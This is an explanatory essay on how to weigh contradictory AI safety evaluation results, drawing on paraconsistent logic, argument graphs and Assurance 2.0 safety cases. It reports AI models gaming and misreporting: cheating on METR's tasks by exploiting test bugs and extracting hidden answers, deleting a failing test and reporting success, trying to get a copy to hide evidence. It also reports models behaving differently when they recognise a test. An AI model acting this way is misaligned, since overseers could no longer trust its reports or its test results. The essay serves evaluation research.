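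A high and a low figure can both be correct if one was measured with the model's safeguards off and the other with them on. An evaluator testing what a model is capable of will usually switch the safeguards off, while one testing what an ordinary user could get from it will leave them on. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had both the final model and a version it calls "railfree". Results from two such versions measure different things, even if a summary lists them in the same column.

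Tasks differ in length as well as content, and a longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that M took 10 actions in each of the developer's tasks and 300 in each of the evaluator's. Each team would then have observed 30,000 actions, with no violations in the developer's set and six in the evaluator's. If every action carried the same risk, all six would fall in the evaluator's set about once in 64 attempts. That is still unlikely, but the gap is far smaller than when violations are counted per task. Counting by action would still not support the claim, because the developer set its limit per task and a customer's long task counts as one.

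### How scoring changed METR's estimate

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule alone can change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would be scored on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

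METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The three figures come from the same set of runs, so the underlying observations don't conflict. The figures measure different things because they treat runs with shortcuts differently. The 11.3-hour figure estimates how long a task the model completes while keeping to the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have completed some tasks without the shortcuts it took. The figure of over 270 hours counts shortcuts as successes and extrapolates beyond the task lengths tested. Discarding the runs with shortcuts left METR with no data on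 several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

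Arguing from the trend is reasonable when the main measurement fails, but it is weaker than measuring because it cannot detect a model that departs from the trend. METR also depended on the developer, OpenAI, for the scores, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and reports that it changed no conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The conclusion might well be true, but comparing the three figures adds little support for it, since the comparison mainly shows that the test could not settle the question.

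The cheating is better evidence about a different claim, which is how the model behaves. METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to instruct another copy to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly much of this happened, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a future model showed far fewer such signs, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. A reviewer who later compares a clean result with this one therefore can't assume that the cleaner model is safer.

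### Whether chance explains the gap between A and B

In result A, agent M completed 3,000 tasks without a violation. If M oversteps with probability *p* in each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability of *n* tasks without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tasks the bound is 0.1%, almost exactly the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000. With fewer than 2,995 clean tasks, the bound would have been above the limit.

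Result B's rate of 6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 12.6%. The lower end is some 22 times the upper bound from A. To see whether bad luck could produce the difference, suppose that M's true rate in the evaluator's tasks was 0.1%. The probability of six or more violations in 100 tasks would then be

P(X ≥ 6) = Σₖ₌₆¹⁰⁰ C(100, *k*) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in a billion. Someone might object that nobody knows the true rate. A second calculation avoids the problem. If six violations had fallen at random among all 3,100 tasks, the probability that every one of them landed in the evaluator's 100 is also about one in a billion, whatever the underlying rate.

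Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but the tasks in DeepMind's awareness tests were not. If M's 3,000 tasks were variations on 300 situations, the upper bound from A would rise to about 1%. Even then, the probability of the gap arising by chance would be only about 1 in 4,600. The evaluator's tasks need the same check, because six violations in near-copies of a single scenario would be little more evidence than one violation.

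A dispute about scoring could also change the answer. Suppose the two teams exchanged transcripts and agreed that five of the six violations should not have been counted. A model that oversteps in 1 task in 1,000 has a nearly 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks, so the one remaining violation would not be very surprising. If two or three of the six still counted, the gap would still need explaining.

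Suppose, then, that the violations stand and that both teams used the same version, tools and safeguards. A and B must be measuring different things, and neither is the rate in real use. Real use is a mixture. If a share *q* of M's tasks resembles the evaluator's and the remainder resembles the developer's, then

overall rate = *q* × (rate in tasks like B's) + (1 − *q*) × (rate in tasks like A's).

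If the first rate is 6% and the second is zero, the claim holds only if 0.06*q* is below 0.001, so *q* must be below about 1.7%, or 1 task in 60. The limit on *q* would be 4.5% at the lower end of B's interval and 0.8% at the upper end.

The disagreement now depends on what tasks customers will give M, which the developer can investigate. It can examine how people used its earlier products, ask the customers who are waiting for M, or run a small trial and count the tasks that resemble the evaluator's. If 5% did, the expected rate would be 0.3%, three times the limit, and the claim would fail even at the lower end of B's interval. Which tasks count as similar depends on why M oversteps. The developer should count long tasks if length is the cause, but not if the cause is the vagueness of the evaluator's instructions. It can look for the cause in the six transcripts.

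### Benchmark scores and novices in the laboratory

Evidence about biological risk has a similar gap between two kinds of result. The worry is that AI models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory, using a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

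The participants worked alone in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

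Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI assistance cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about two and a half, or anything in between. The researchers had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40% and 19% respectively. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

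Other measurements from the trial point towards some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI assistance raises success in a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The null result for the full workflow is compatible with the signs of progress within it, since people can get further without finishing.

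The benchmark scores and the trial result do not meet several of the conditions for a contradiction. A benchmark measures how well the model answers questions written by experts, whereas the trial measured what beginners could do with the answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models also often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents in the molecular cloning task.

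It is harder to settle whether the test drew out the models' full capability. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Better-trained users might have done better, but participants who used the models more did not succeed more often in cell culture, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Hong and colleagues accept that benchmarks may overstate the help a beginner gets, while their trial may understate what a more proficient user could achieve.

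The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It cannot rule out that they doubled a small success rate, which might matter a great deal if many people tried. It also does not cover experienced scientists, newer models or specialised biology tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A developer could not use the trial to argue that a 2026 model lacks the ability to make beginners competent, but it could cite the trial and still rate its model as dangerous as a precaution without contradicting itself.

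### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The last check for agent M comes from finding C. Models now remark more often that they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model recognised tests too often for the results to be reliable.

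To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers use a technique called steering. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with the idea of being tested, suppress it, and see whether behaviour changes. Counting the model's remarks about being tested does not show this. Comparing transcripts with and without such remarks is not much better, because the requests that look most like tests may also be the most obviously harmful ones, which a model would refuse anyway.

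When Anthropic suppressed several such patterns in Sonnet 4.5, the results fitted the worrying hypothesis. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, describes how suppressing a pattern for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. The effect was smaller in Claude Opus 4.6. According to its system card (the developer's published report on a model), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and effects on other tests were limited. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports similar results, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card reports significantly more remarks about tests than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

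Anthropic offered two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real deployment than in the tests. Or considering whether it is being tested may be one of the ways it recognises a misuse attempt, in which case it would do the same with a real user and the tests would be accurate. Mowshowitz remarks that finding out which is right should not be so difficult. Steering alone cannot settle the question, because steering the model away from considering whether it is being tested makes it more likely to help with misuse under both readings.

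Another problem with steering is that the suppressed pattern may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If so, steering would make the model refuse less even if its belief about being tested had no influence on its refusals. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem in QwQ-32B, an open model. The researchers looked for the individual units (neurons) whose activity differed most between sentences in which the model remarked on a test and the rest of its reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary average activity almost eliminated the remarks, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

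Refusals also fell, even in responses that had contained no remark about testing. The remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the drop. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of those neurons' output that feeds directly into refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, while the remarks stayed suppressed. So about half of the apparent effect of evaluation awareness came from the overlap. Some of the rest could reflect the model recognizing a test without saying so. The experiment covers only refusals in one model and does not show how large the overlap was in Anthropic's experiments, but it is a good reason not to take any steering result at face value.

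Any count of remarks, including the 600 in finding C, misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models. In each, they could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations with moderate success, yet at least 93.9% of the responses to test prompts showed no sign of recognition. Across individual prompts, the internal signal was barely related to the remarks, with correlations always below 0.19. This may be partly because the internal signal reflects the style of benchmark questions, since the study compared benchmarks with real users' chats. Even so, a transcript without a remark is poor evidence that the model noticed nothing.

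The Mythos Preview card describes a case of apparent silent recognition. Anthropic had told the model to make five failing software tests pass without changing the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but a tool that translates its internal activity into words produced phrases such as "grading will check this", and signs of such reasoning appeared over roughly a tenth of the text. A second tool found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusted the first tool because it suspected that the second was too limited to detect such thinking. According to *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of audit transcripts.

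Counting methods can also disagree about the same model. According to Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 remarked on tests more often than recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. A developer in that position should explain in the safety case why the results differ and why it chose one over the other, so that readers can tell whether it preferred the better measurement or the more convenient one.

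Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, either. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) classified remarks about being tested according to the kind of test the model described. When Qwen3-32B, another open model, treated a harmful request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Inserting such remarks into its reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. In result B, M may have overstepped more than it would with a customer's files if it treated the evaluator's simulated files as unreal and finishing the job as all that counted.

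Sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose, is a related worry for tests of ability. When one team gets a model to do something and another does not, the success is usually better evidence of what the model can do, because a model cannot succeed at a task beyond its ability unless it cheats or the test is faulty. But the claim about Agent M concerns what it tends to do, so neither result automatically takes priority.

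The experiments on awareness found a marked effect in Sonnet 4.5, modest effects in later Claude models and hardly any from the remarks in QwQ-32B. These results look inconsistent, but they fail the same checks as A and B, because the researchers used different models, suppressed different things and measured different behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, likewise found that detecting a test, changing behaviour in response and being open to correction by intervention can diverge substantially. The experiments do establish that recognition, or something closely tied to it, can change behaviour in some models. They offer little guidance on the size of the effect in M, because most of the clear effects concern requests for harmful help, and M's violations are things it does on its own initiative. The developer would have to run the experiment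 on M to measure the effect there.

Until it does, result A is weaker than it looks. If the developer sets aside the 600 transcripts in which M mentioned a test, 0 violations in the remaining 2,400 tasks give an upper bound of about 0.125%, which exceeds the 0.1% limit. The calculation about real use also depends on A, because it assumed that M never oversteps in ordinary tasks. If M oversteps in 0.05% of ordinary tasks when nothing suggests a test, the share of tasks that can resemble the evaluator's without pushing the overall rate above the limit falls from 1.7% to about 0.8%. If M oversteps in 0.1% of them, that share falls to zero.

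## Reasoning from a case that contains a contradiction

Sometimes the checks leave a disagreement in place, or the experiment that would settle it will finish only after the decision is due. The team then has to reason from a record that contradicts itself. For agent M, the invented example, four statements are enough to produce a contradiction:

1. M committed no violations in the developer's 3,000 tasks (result A).
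2. If M committed no violations in those tasks, it meets its limit of fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 tasks in use.
3. M committed 6 violations in the evaluator's 100 tasks (result B).
4. If M committed 6 violations in those tasks, it does not meet its limit in use.

Nobody disputes the two counts, and they are compatible. The contradiction comes from the warrants, statements 2 and 4, which lead from the counts to opposite conclusions about real use.

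### How a contradiction proves anything

In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, anyone who accepts both a claim and its negation can prove any statement. For agent M, the proof takes four steps.

1. M meets its limit. (This follows from result A and its warrant.)
2. Either M meets its limit or the board should deploy M today. (An "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true.)
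3. M does not meet its limit. (This follows from result B and its warrant.)
4. The board should deploy M today. (Step 3 rules out one part of step 2, which leaves the other.)

Logicians call this explosion. The conclusion is unrelated to the evidence, and the same steps would prove that the board should delete M. No board would accept such a proof, but a program that answers questions about a safety case by classical rules would treat every step as valid. Authors can also rely on contradictory results without noticing. M's developer might cite result A in one chapter to show that M needs little monitoring, and result B in another to show that outside tests catch violations. Each chapter reads well alone, but the case as a whole depends on two results that contradict each other.

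A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not prove every statement. Logics can block this inference in several ways, which treat the evidence about M quite differently.

### Consistent subsets

One remedy, which Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor worked out in 1970, is to reason only from maximal consistent subsets of the record. Each is a group of statements that do not contradict each other, but would if anyone added another statement from the record. The four statements about M have four such subsets, each of which omits one statement. Nobody disputes the counts, so it makes little sense to omit one. If the team treats the counts as fixed, two subsets remain.

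| The team keeps | The team sets aside | What follows (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Both counts and the warrant for A | The warrant for B | M meets its limit |
| Both counts and the warrant for B | The warrant for A | M does not meet its limit |

Under the cautious rule, the team accepts only what follows from every subset. It can accept both counts and that at least one of the warrants is false. It can accept neither that M meets its limit nor that M does not. The proof of "deploy" also fails, because no subset contains both halves of the contradiction. Under a more permissive rule, the team would accept whatever follows from at least one subset, but the developer and the evaluator could then each keep the conclusion they started with.

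The method's result depends on how statements are worded. If the developer had written "M committed no violations in 3,000 tasks, so it meets its limit" as a single statement, the team could not set aside the inference without also discarding the count. The number of subsets also grows quickly, and ten separate conflicts would produce 1,024. A more serious problem for M is that finding C, M's remarks in 600 transcripts that it is being tested, has no effect. It is a reason to doubt the warrant for A, but it does not contradict that warrant, so both subsets remain. The team could rank the warrants and prefer the subset that keeps the better one, but the ranking would then determine which subset the team accepts.

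### Belnap's four values

In *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977), Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that receives information from several sources, some of them mistaken. For each statement, the computer records whether any source has reported it true and whether any source has reported it false, which gives the statement one of four values.

| Statement about agent M (invented) | Reported true by | Reported false by | Value |
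|---|---|---|---|
| M committed no violations in the developer's 3,000 tasks | Result A | Nobody | True |
| M committed no violations in the evaluator's 100 tasks | Nobody | Result B | False |
| M meets its limit in use | Result A, with its warrant | Result B, with its warrant | Both |
| M behaves in use as it does in the test suite | Nobody | Nobody | Neither |

These values describe the record. In the world, M either meets its limit or does not.

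The proof of "deploy" now fails at its last step. The "or" statement counts as reported true because one of its parts, "M meets its limit", is reported true, but the denial of that part also counts as reported true. With both reports in the record, the denial no longer guarantees that the other part, "the board should deploy M", is true, and nobody has reported that it is.

The values "both" and "neither" distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, but Belnap's logic does not always support an inference that investigators need. Suppose M's six violations came either from the length of the tasks or from vague instructions, and the team has ruled out vague instructions. The team would naturally conclude that length was the cause. Belnap's logic does not guarantee this conclusion, because the record might contain some reports that the instructions were vague and others that they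 were not.

The value of a combined claim can also mislead. "M meets its limit and behaves in use as it does in the test suite" joins a "both" to a "neither", and its value is "false", since one part is reported false and the whole is not reported true. A manager who saw only that value would not know that the evidence conflicts on one part and is missing on the other. The values also don't record how strong the evidence is. The disputed claim would still be "both" if the evaluator had found 60 violations instead of 6, and finding C leaves it at "both" too.

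### Rules with exceptions and priorities

Finding C matters because the warrant for result A has exceptions, and defeasible logic lets authors write them down. The textbook rule is that birds fly, unless they are penguins. Two rules of this kind for agent M could be:

- **Rule A:** A model that commits no violations in 3,000 test tasks normally meets its limit, unless it often recognises the tests.
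- **Rule B:** A model that commits 6 violations in 100 long simulated tasks normally does not meet its limit, unless those tasks are unlike real use.

If the team knew only the two counts, the rules would support opposite conclusions, and neither would follow under a cautious logic. A priority between the rules can resolve the conflict. A reviewer might rank rule B higher because customers will give M long tasks, while the developer might rank rule A higher because 3,000 tasks are more than 100. Whoever sets the priority determines the conclusion, so the priority needs its own justification, and the team should ideally agree on it before anyone sees the results.

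A common principle is to prefer the more specific rule, which is why penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. For M, this would favour rule B for long tasks and keep rule A for short ones. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the answer depended on the share of customers' tasks that resemble the evaluator's.

Finding C makes a priority between rules A and B unnecessary, because it triggers the exception in rule A and that rule then yields no conclusion. Since no other rule competes with rule B, the team provisionally concludes that M does not meet its limit. It would withdraw this conclusion if it learned that the evaluator's tasks were unlike real use. The method works well here because the rules already included the right exceptions, but a missing exception cannot block a rule until someone adds it.

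### Argument graphs

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the contents of arguments and looking only at which ones attack which. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one to another means that accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. In the graph for agent M, argument A goes from result A to the claim that M meets its limit, and argument B goes from result B to the opposite claim. A and B attack each other. Argument C, which is based on M's remarks about being tested, attacks A, and nothing attacks C.

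In the cautious reading of such a graph, called the grounded reading, the team accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats both steps on the remaining arguments until nothing changes. For M, the team accepts C and so rejects A. Because A was the only attacker of B, the team accepts B as well.

Suppose the developer repeats its 3,000 tasks without the cues that let M recognize them as tests, and again finds no violations. This re-run, D, attacks C, because M's recognition of the tests no longer seems to explain its clean record. The team accepts D and rejects C. A and B still attack each other, so each still has an attacker and the procedure stops.

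A more permissive reading allows any position that someone could defend. Such a position contains no arguments that attack each other, counters every attack from outside, and is as large as possible. D and A form one such position, because A attacks B in return and D attacks C. D and B form another.

| Stage (invented example) | Attacks | Accepted under the cautious reading | Defensible positions |
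|---|---|---|---|
| Before the re-run | A and B attack each other; C attacks A | B and C | B with C |
| After the re-run | The same, and D attacks C | D only | D with A, or D with B |

Until the re-run, the graph favoured the conclusion that M breaks its limit. The re-run helped the developer but did not establish that M meets the limit. The cautious reading is right for a deployment decision because the developer bears the burden of proof. A developer free to choose among defensible positions would choose the one that includes A.

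A single unanswered objection can also reverse the graph's outcome. A reviewer might object that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so, and that the developer removed only the cues it had thought of. If nobody answers, the team has to reject D, accept C again, reject A and accept B. The graph gives this one-sentence objection the same force as 3,000 test runs. *Defeater Cards* sensibly suggests recording the reasoning and assumptions behind any decision to dismiss a defeater. For C, the developer would write down its assumption that it had removed every cue M reacts to, and reviewers could then test that assumption.

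The arrows are also judgements. If the developer and the evaluator each limited its conclusions to tasks like its own, A and B would no longer attack each other. The team could then accept A, B and D together, but it would have no argument about real use as a whole.

D's effect on confidence in A is less clear. In the graph, D only returns A to the position it had before anyone raised C. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether answering a doubt should only restore the earlier confidence or raise it further. Supporters of eliminative argumentation think it should raise it further. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that works this way, called Baconian probability, which gives the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. Agent M would go from 0|2 to 1|2 after the re-run. But the count treats all doubts as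 equal, so the developer could reach 9|10 by listing and answering eight easy ones while result B remains unanswered.

### Living with a contradiction for a time

Software engineers have argued for some time that contradictions should be kept on record. In *Making Inconsistency Respectable* (1991), Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter objected to treating every inconsistency as an error to delete. They argued that people often treat an inconsistency as a signal to act, for instance by asking a question or starting an investigation. A tax office that holds two contradictory returns from the same person should keep both, because the contradiction is its reason to investigate.

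Bashar Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook and Alessandra Russo applied the idea to programming in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development* (2001). Working developers routinely tolerated inconsistencies, although much research had aimed to remove them as soon as they were detected. Depending on the cause and likely impact of an inconsistency, developers might reasonably leave it in place and use it to find out what they had misunderstood.

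The argument applies to agent M's record. Deleting result B would make the record consistent, but it would also remove the only evidence about long tasks. Deleting result A would remove most of the observations. If the team chose between them early, it would also stop asking why the results differ, and the answer could show which customers can use M safely. Inconsistency tolerance preserves this information by keeping contradictory statements on record and controlling which conclusions can be drawn from them.

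The analogy is limited because a software team can usually correct a muddled specification in the next version, but a customer may not recover the files that M deletes. So it is reasonable to tolerate the contradiction in the working record, but much less reasonable to treat the claim as established while the contradiction remains. The team should at least write down who is investigating and which decisions must wait for the answer.

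### Assurance 2.0's stricter rule

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that developers may leave doubts uninvestigated while building a safety case, but expect them to resolve those doubts before the final evaluation. During construction, developers can also assess the finished part of the case and ignore the missing parts, although ignoring them in a final evaluation would be "catastrophic".

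Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, decided against using defeasible reasoning to assess cases with open defeaters. Defeasible reasoning is a way to draw conclusions from conflicting premises, but they want to know only which parts of the case are in dispute, so that the team can repair them. In their view, a defeater that succeeds against the main argument should exist only briefly, until the developer changes the argument or the system. A finished case can keep the old defeaters as commentary and can include a doubt that the developer has openly accepted as a minor risk.

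Each claim is true, false or unsupported. The effect of a defeater depends on its kind. An exploratory defeater raises a doubt about some part of the case. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here" and doesn't have to state the opposite of any claim. An exact defeater states the negation of a claim, and authors use it as a step in the main argument, usually to refute the defeater.

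| State of the defeater | Effect of an exploratory defeater on the claim | Effect of an exact defeater on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet investigated, or not settled | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained | Unsupported | False |
| Refuted | Same status as if the defeater were absent | True |

Finding C raises an unresolved doubt (an exploratory defeater) about the justification for result A. Re-run D might refute that doubt, but the claim that M meets its limit would still be unsupported because of result B.

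Result B could be the basis for either kind of defeater. The exact defeater would be "M oversteps in at least 1 in 1,000 tasks in use". To sustain it, the evaluator would have to show that its 100 tasks represent real use, which nobody has done, so both the exact defeater and the developer's claim would be unsupported. The tool for Assurance 2.0 also ignores any other support for a claim targeted by an exact defeater, so it would ignore result A. An exploratory defeater fits result B better, because the result raises a serious doubt about the claim without settling it.

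Assurance 2.0 is more cautious than Dung's graph, in which B stood before the re-run and the team concluded that M breaks its limit. Under Assurance 2.0, the team concludes only that nobody has shown that M meets the limit. That may be all the board needs if the developer bears the burden of proof.

A claim is also unsupported if any claim beneath it is false, or if its side claim (this method's term for a warrant written as a claim) is false. The unsupported claim may still be true, and concluding that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, if the team proves that the developer's test suite does not resemble real use, result A no longer supports the claim about M, but M may still meet its limit.

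Bloomfield and colleagues mention a second reason, closely related to explosion. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a false premise is compatible with any conclusion. Marking the claim above as unsupported prevents anyone from drawing a conclusion from the false premise.

Their worked example is a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine, so the light is fine. A reviewer adds an exploratory defeater, the doubt that any of the three may work now but fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life LED, which refutes the doubt about the bulb. But nobody has examined how long the switch and wiring will last, so the defeater remains open and the claim that the light is fine is unsupported. The electrician now has to add an argument about whether the light will keep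 working. Agent M's developer would be in much the same position after the re-run, with one doubt answered and another still blocking the claim.

A board that receives the verdict "unsupported" needs to find out whether the defeater was sustained or is still under investigation, because the claim gets the same status either way. If it was sustained, the argument needs revision, and perhaps the system does too. The board also needs to check how the top-level claim is worded. "Unsupported" means that more work is necessary if the claim is "M is safe", but it means the same as "false" if the claim is "this argument establishes that M is safe".

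### Automated checks

Following these rules by hand is easy for agent M but tedious for a large case. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) use s(CASP), a program that answers queries from a set of logical rules and prints a justification for each answer. The people writing the case first put each statement in a fixed form: an object has a property in an environment. In the top-level claim about M, the object would be agent M, the property would be "meets its limit" and the environment would be "real use". Software turns the case into rules, and s(CASP) tries to prove the top-level claim. If that fails, a query for the negation of the claim returns the unresolved defeaters.

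The program can distinguish between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. In Bloomfield and colleagues' translation, a claim with a defeater passes only if someone has proved the defeater false, so an uninvestigated doubt blocks the claim. If a claim passed whenever nobody had proved its defeater, M's developer could dismiss finding C by not investigating it.

Murugesan and colleagues tried several other checks on a safety case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones:

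- **Consistency:** The program looks for properties that cannot both hold, such as having no vulnerabilities and having residual security risks.
- **Adequacy:** It looks for everything a claim requires. The top-level claim about the drone software needed three properties, which were that the software does what its users intend, is correct, and has no harmful side effects.
- **Completeness:** It looks for items of the same type that lack a property the others have. In one run it found that nobody had recorded the security assessment as complete.
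- **Compatible theories:** It looks for reusable pieces of argument that do not belong together, such as ones written for different levels of aviation software assurance.

The fixed form might have helped M's developer more than the logic would have. Result A belongs to the environment "developer's test suite" and result B to "evaluator's long tasks", so a consistency check would find no conflict until someone moved both into "real use". The warrants do this, and the form would make the authors record it.

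People still have to supply the vocabulary and the list of incompatible properties, so the program finds only the kinds of conflict that somebody anticipated. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate industrial cases, but this does not show how many faults the checks catch or miss. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that the tool did not yet handle the method's reasoning about false claims.

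### Whether the finished argument should be deductive

Assurance 2.0 is strictest about the final argument. An argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Gohar and Lutz describe safety arguments as typically inductive, meaning that the lower claims support the one above without guaranteeing it. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, has opposed this practice for years. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), he wrote that the reasoning in a case should approach the standards of mathematical proof, even if the evidence is uncertain.

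*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) gives the full argument, beginning with a puzzle from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees that a clock reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. M's developer could also be right by luck, if M does meet its limit but would have passed the tests even if it did not. Rushby therefore requires an indefeasible justification, which means that nobody can realistically imagine new information that would change the conclusion.

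He then distinguishes the step from evidence to a claim, which is always uncertain and requires people to weigh the evidence, from the step from claims to a further claim. The second kind should be deductive, because any gap in it leaves room for a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates this with an invented claim that a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline within 7 days. The supporting claims cover how quickly the company monitors incidents, revises its safety case and shuts the model down. They guarantee the 7-day limit only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the paper adds that condition as a side claim. A reviewer is then less likely to overlook the possibility of a delay between activities.

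A deductive argument for agent M would need at least three premises: that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks in the developer's suite, that the suite has the same kinds of task as real use in the same proportions, and that M behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Result B casts doubt on the second premise, and finding C casts doubt on the third. Writing the argument this way shows what the developer is asking the board to believe, although both doubts remain.

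Rushby also distinguishes "graduated" doubts, which more of the same evidence can reduce, from "noetic" doubts that something is wrong with the basis of the evidence. The doubt about whether 3,000 tasks are enough is graduated. Finding C raises a noetic doubt, because if M behaves well only when it recognises a test, another 30,000 recognisable tests would not reduce that doubt. Rushby would let the developer manage the doubt about the number of tasks but require it to eliminate the one that C raises.

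Rushby cites critics who say that real systems are too complex and uncertain for deductive arguments. He replies that managing complexity and uncertainty is the whole purpose of a safety case. If the uncertainty is confined to the evidence, reviewers know where to look for it, whereas in an inductive argument it could be anywhere.

A harder objection is that nobody can list every possible defeater. Rushby answers with the example of hazards. An engineer who argues that a system is safe because the team dealt with each hazard on a list cannot be sure the list is complete. The doubt remains, but the engineer can state the list's completeness as a side claim and give reviewers evidence to assess about how the team searched, how diligent it was and how well the method has worked before.

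Philosophers of science raise a similar problem about natural laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no definite end. Some conclude that even scientific laws hold only "other things being equal", and that engineers therefore should not expect more of their own arguments. Rushby concedes that nobody can be certain of having found every condition, but he still wants the author to name the conditions, give evidence that they are sufficient, and stand by them.

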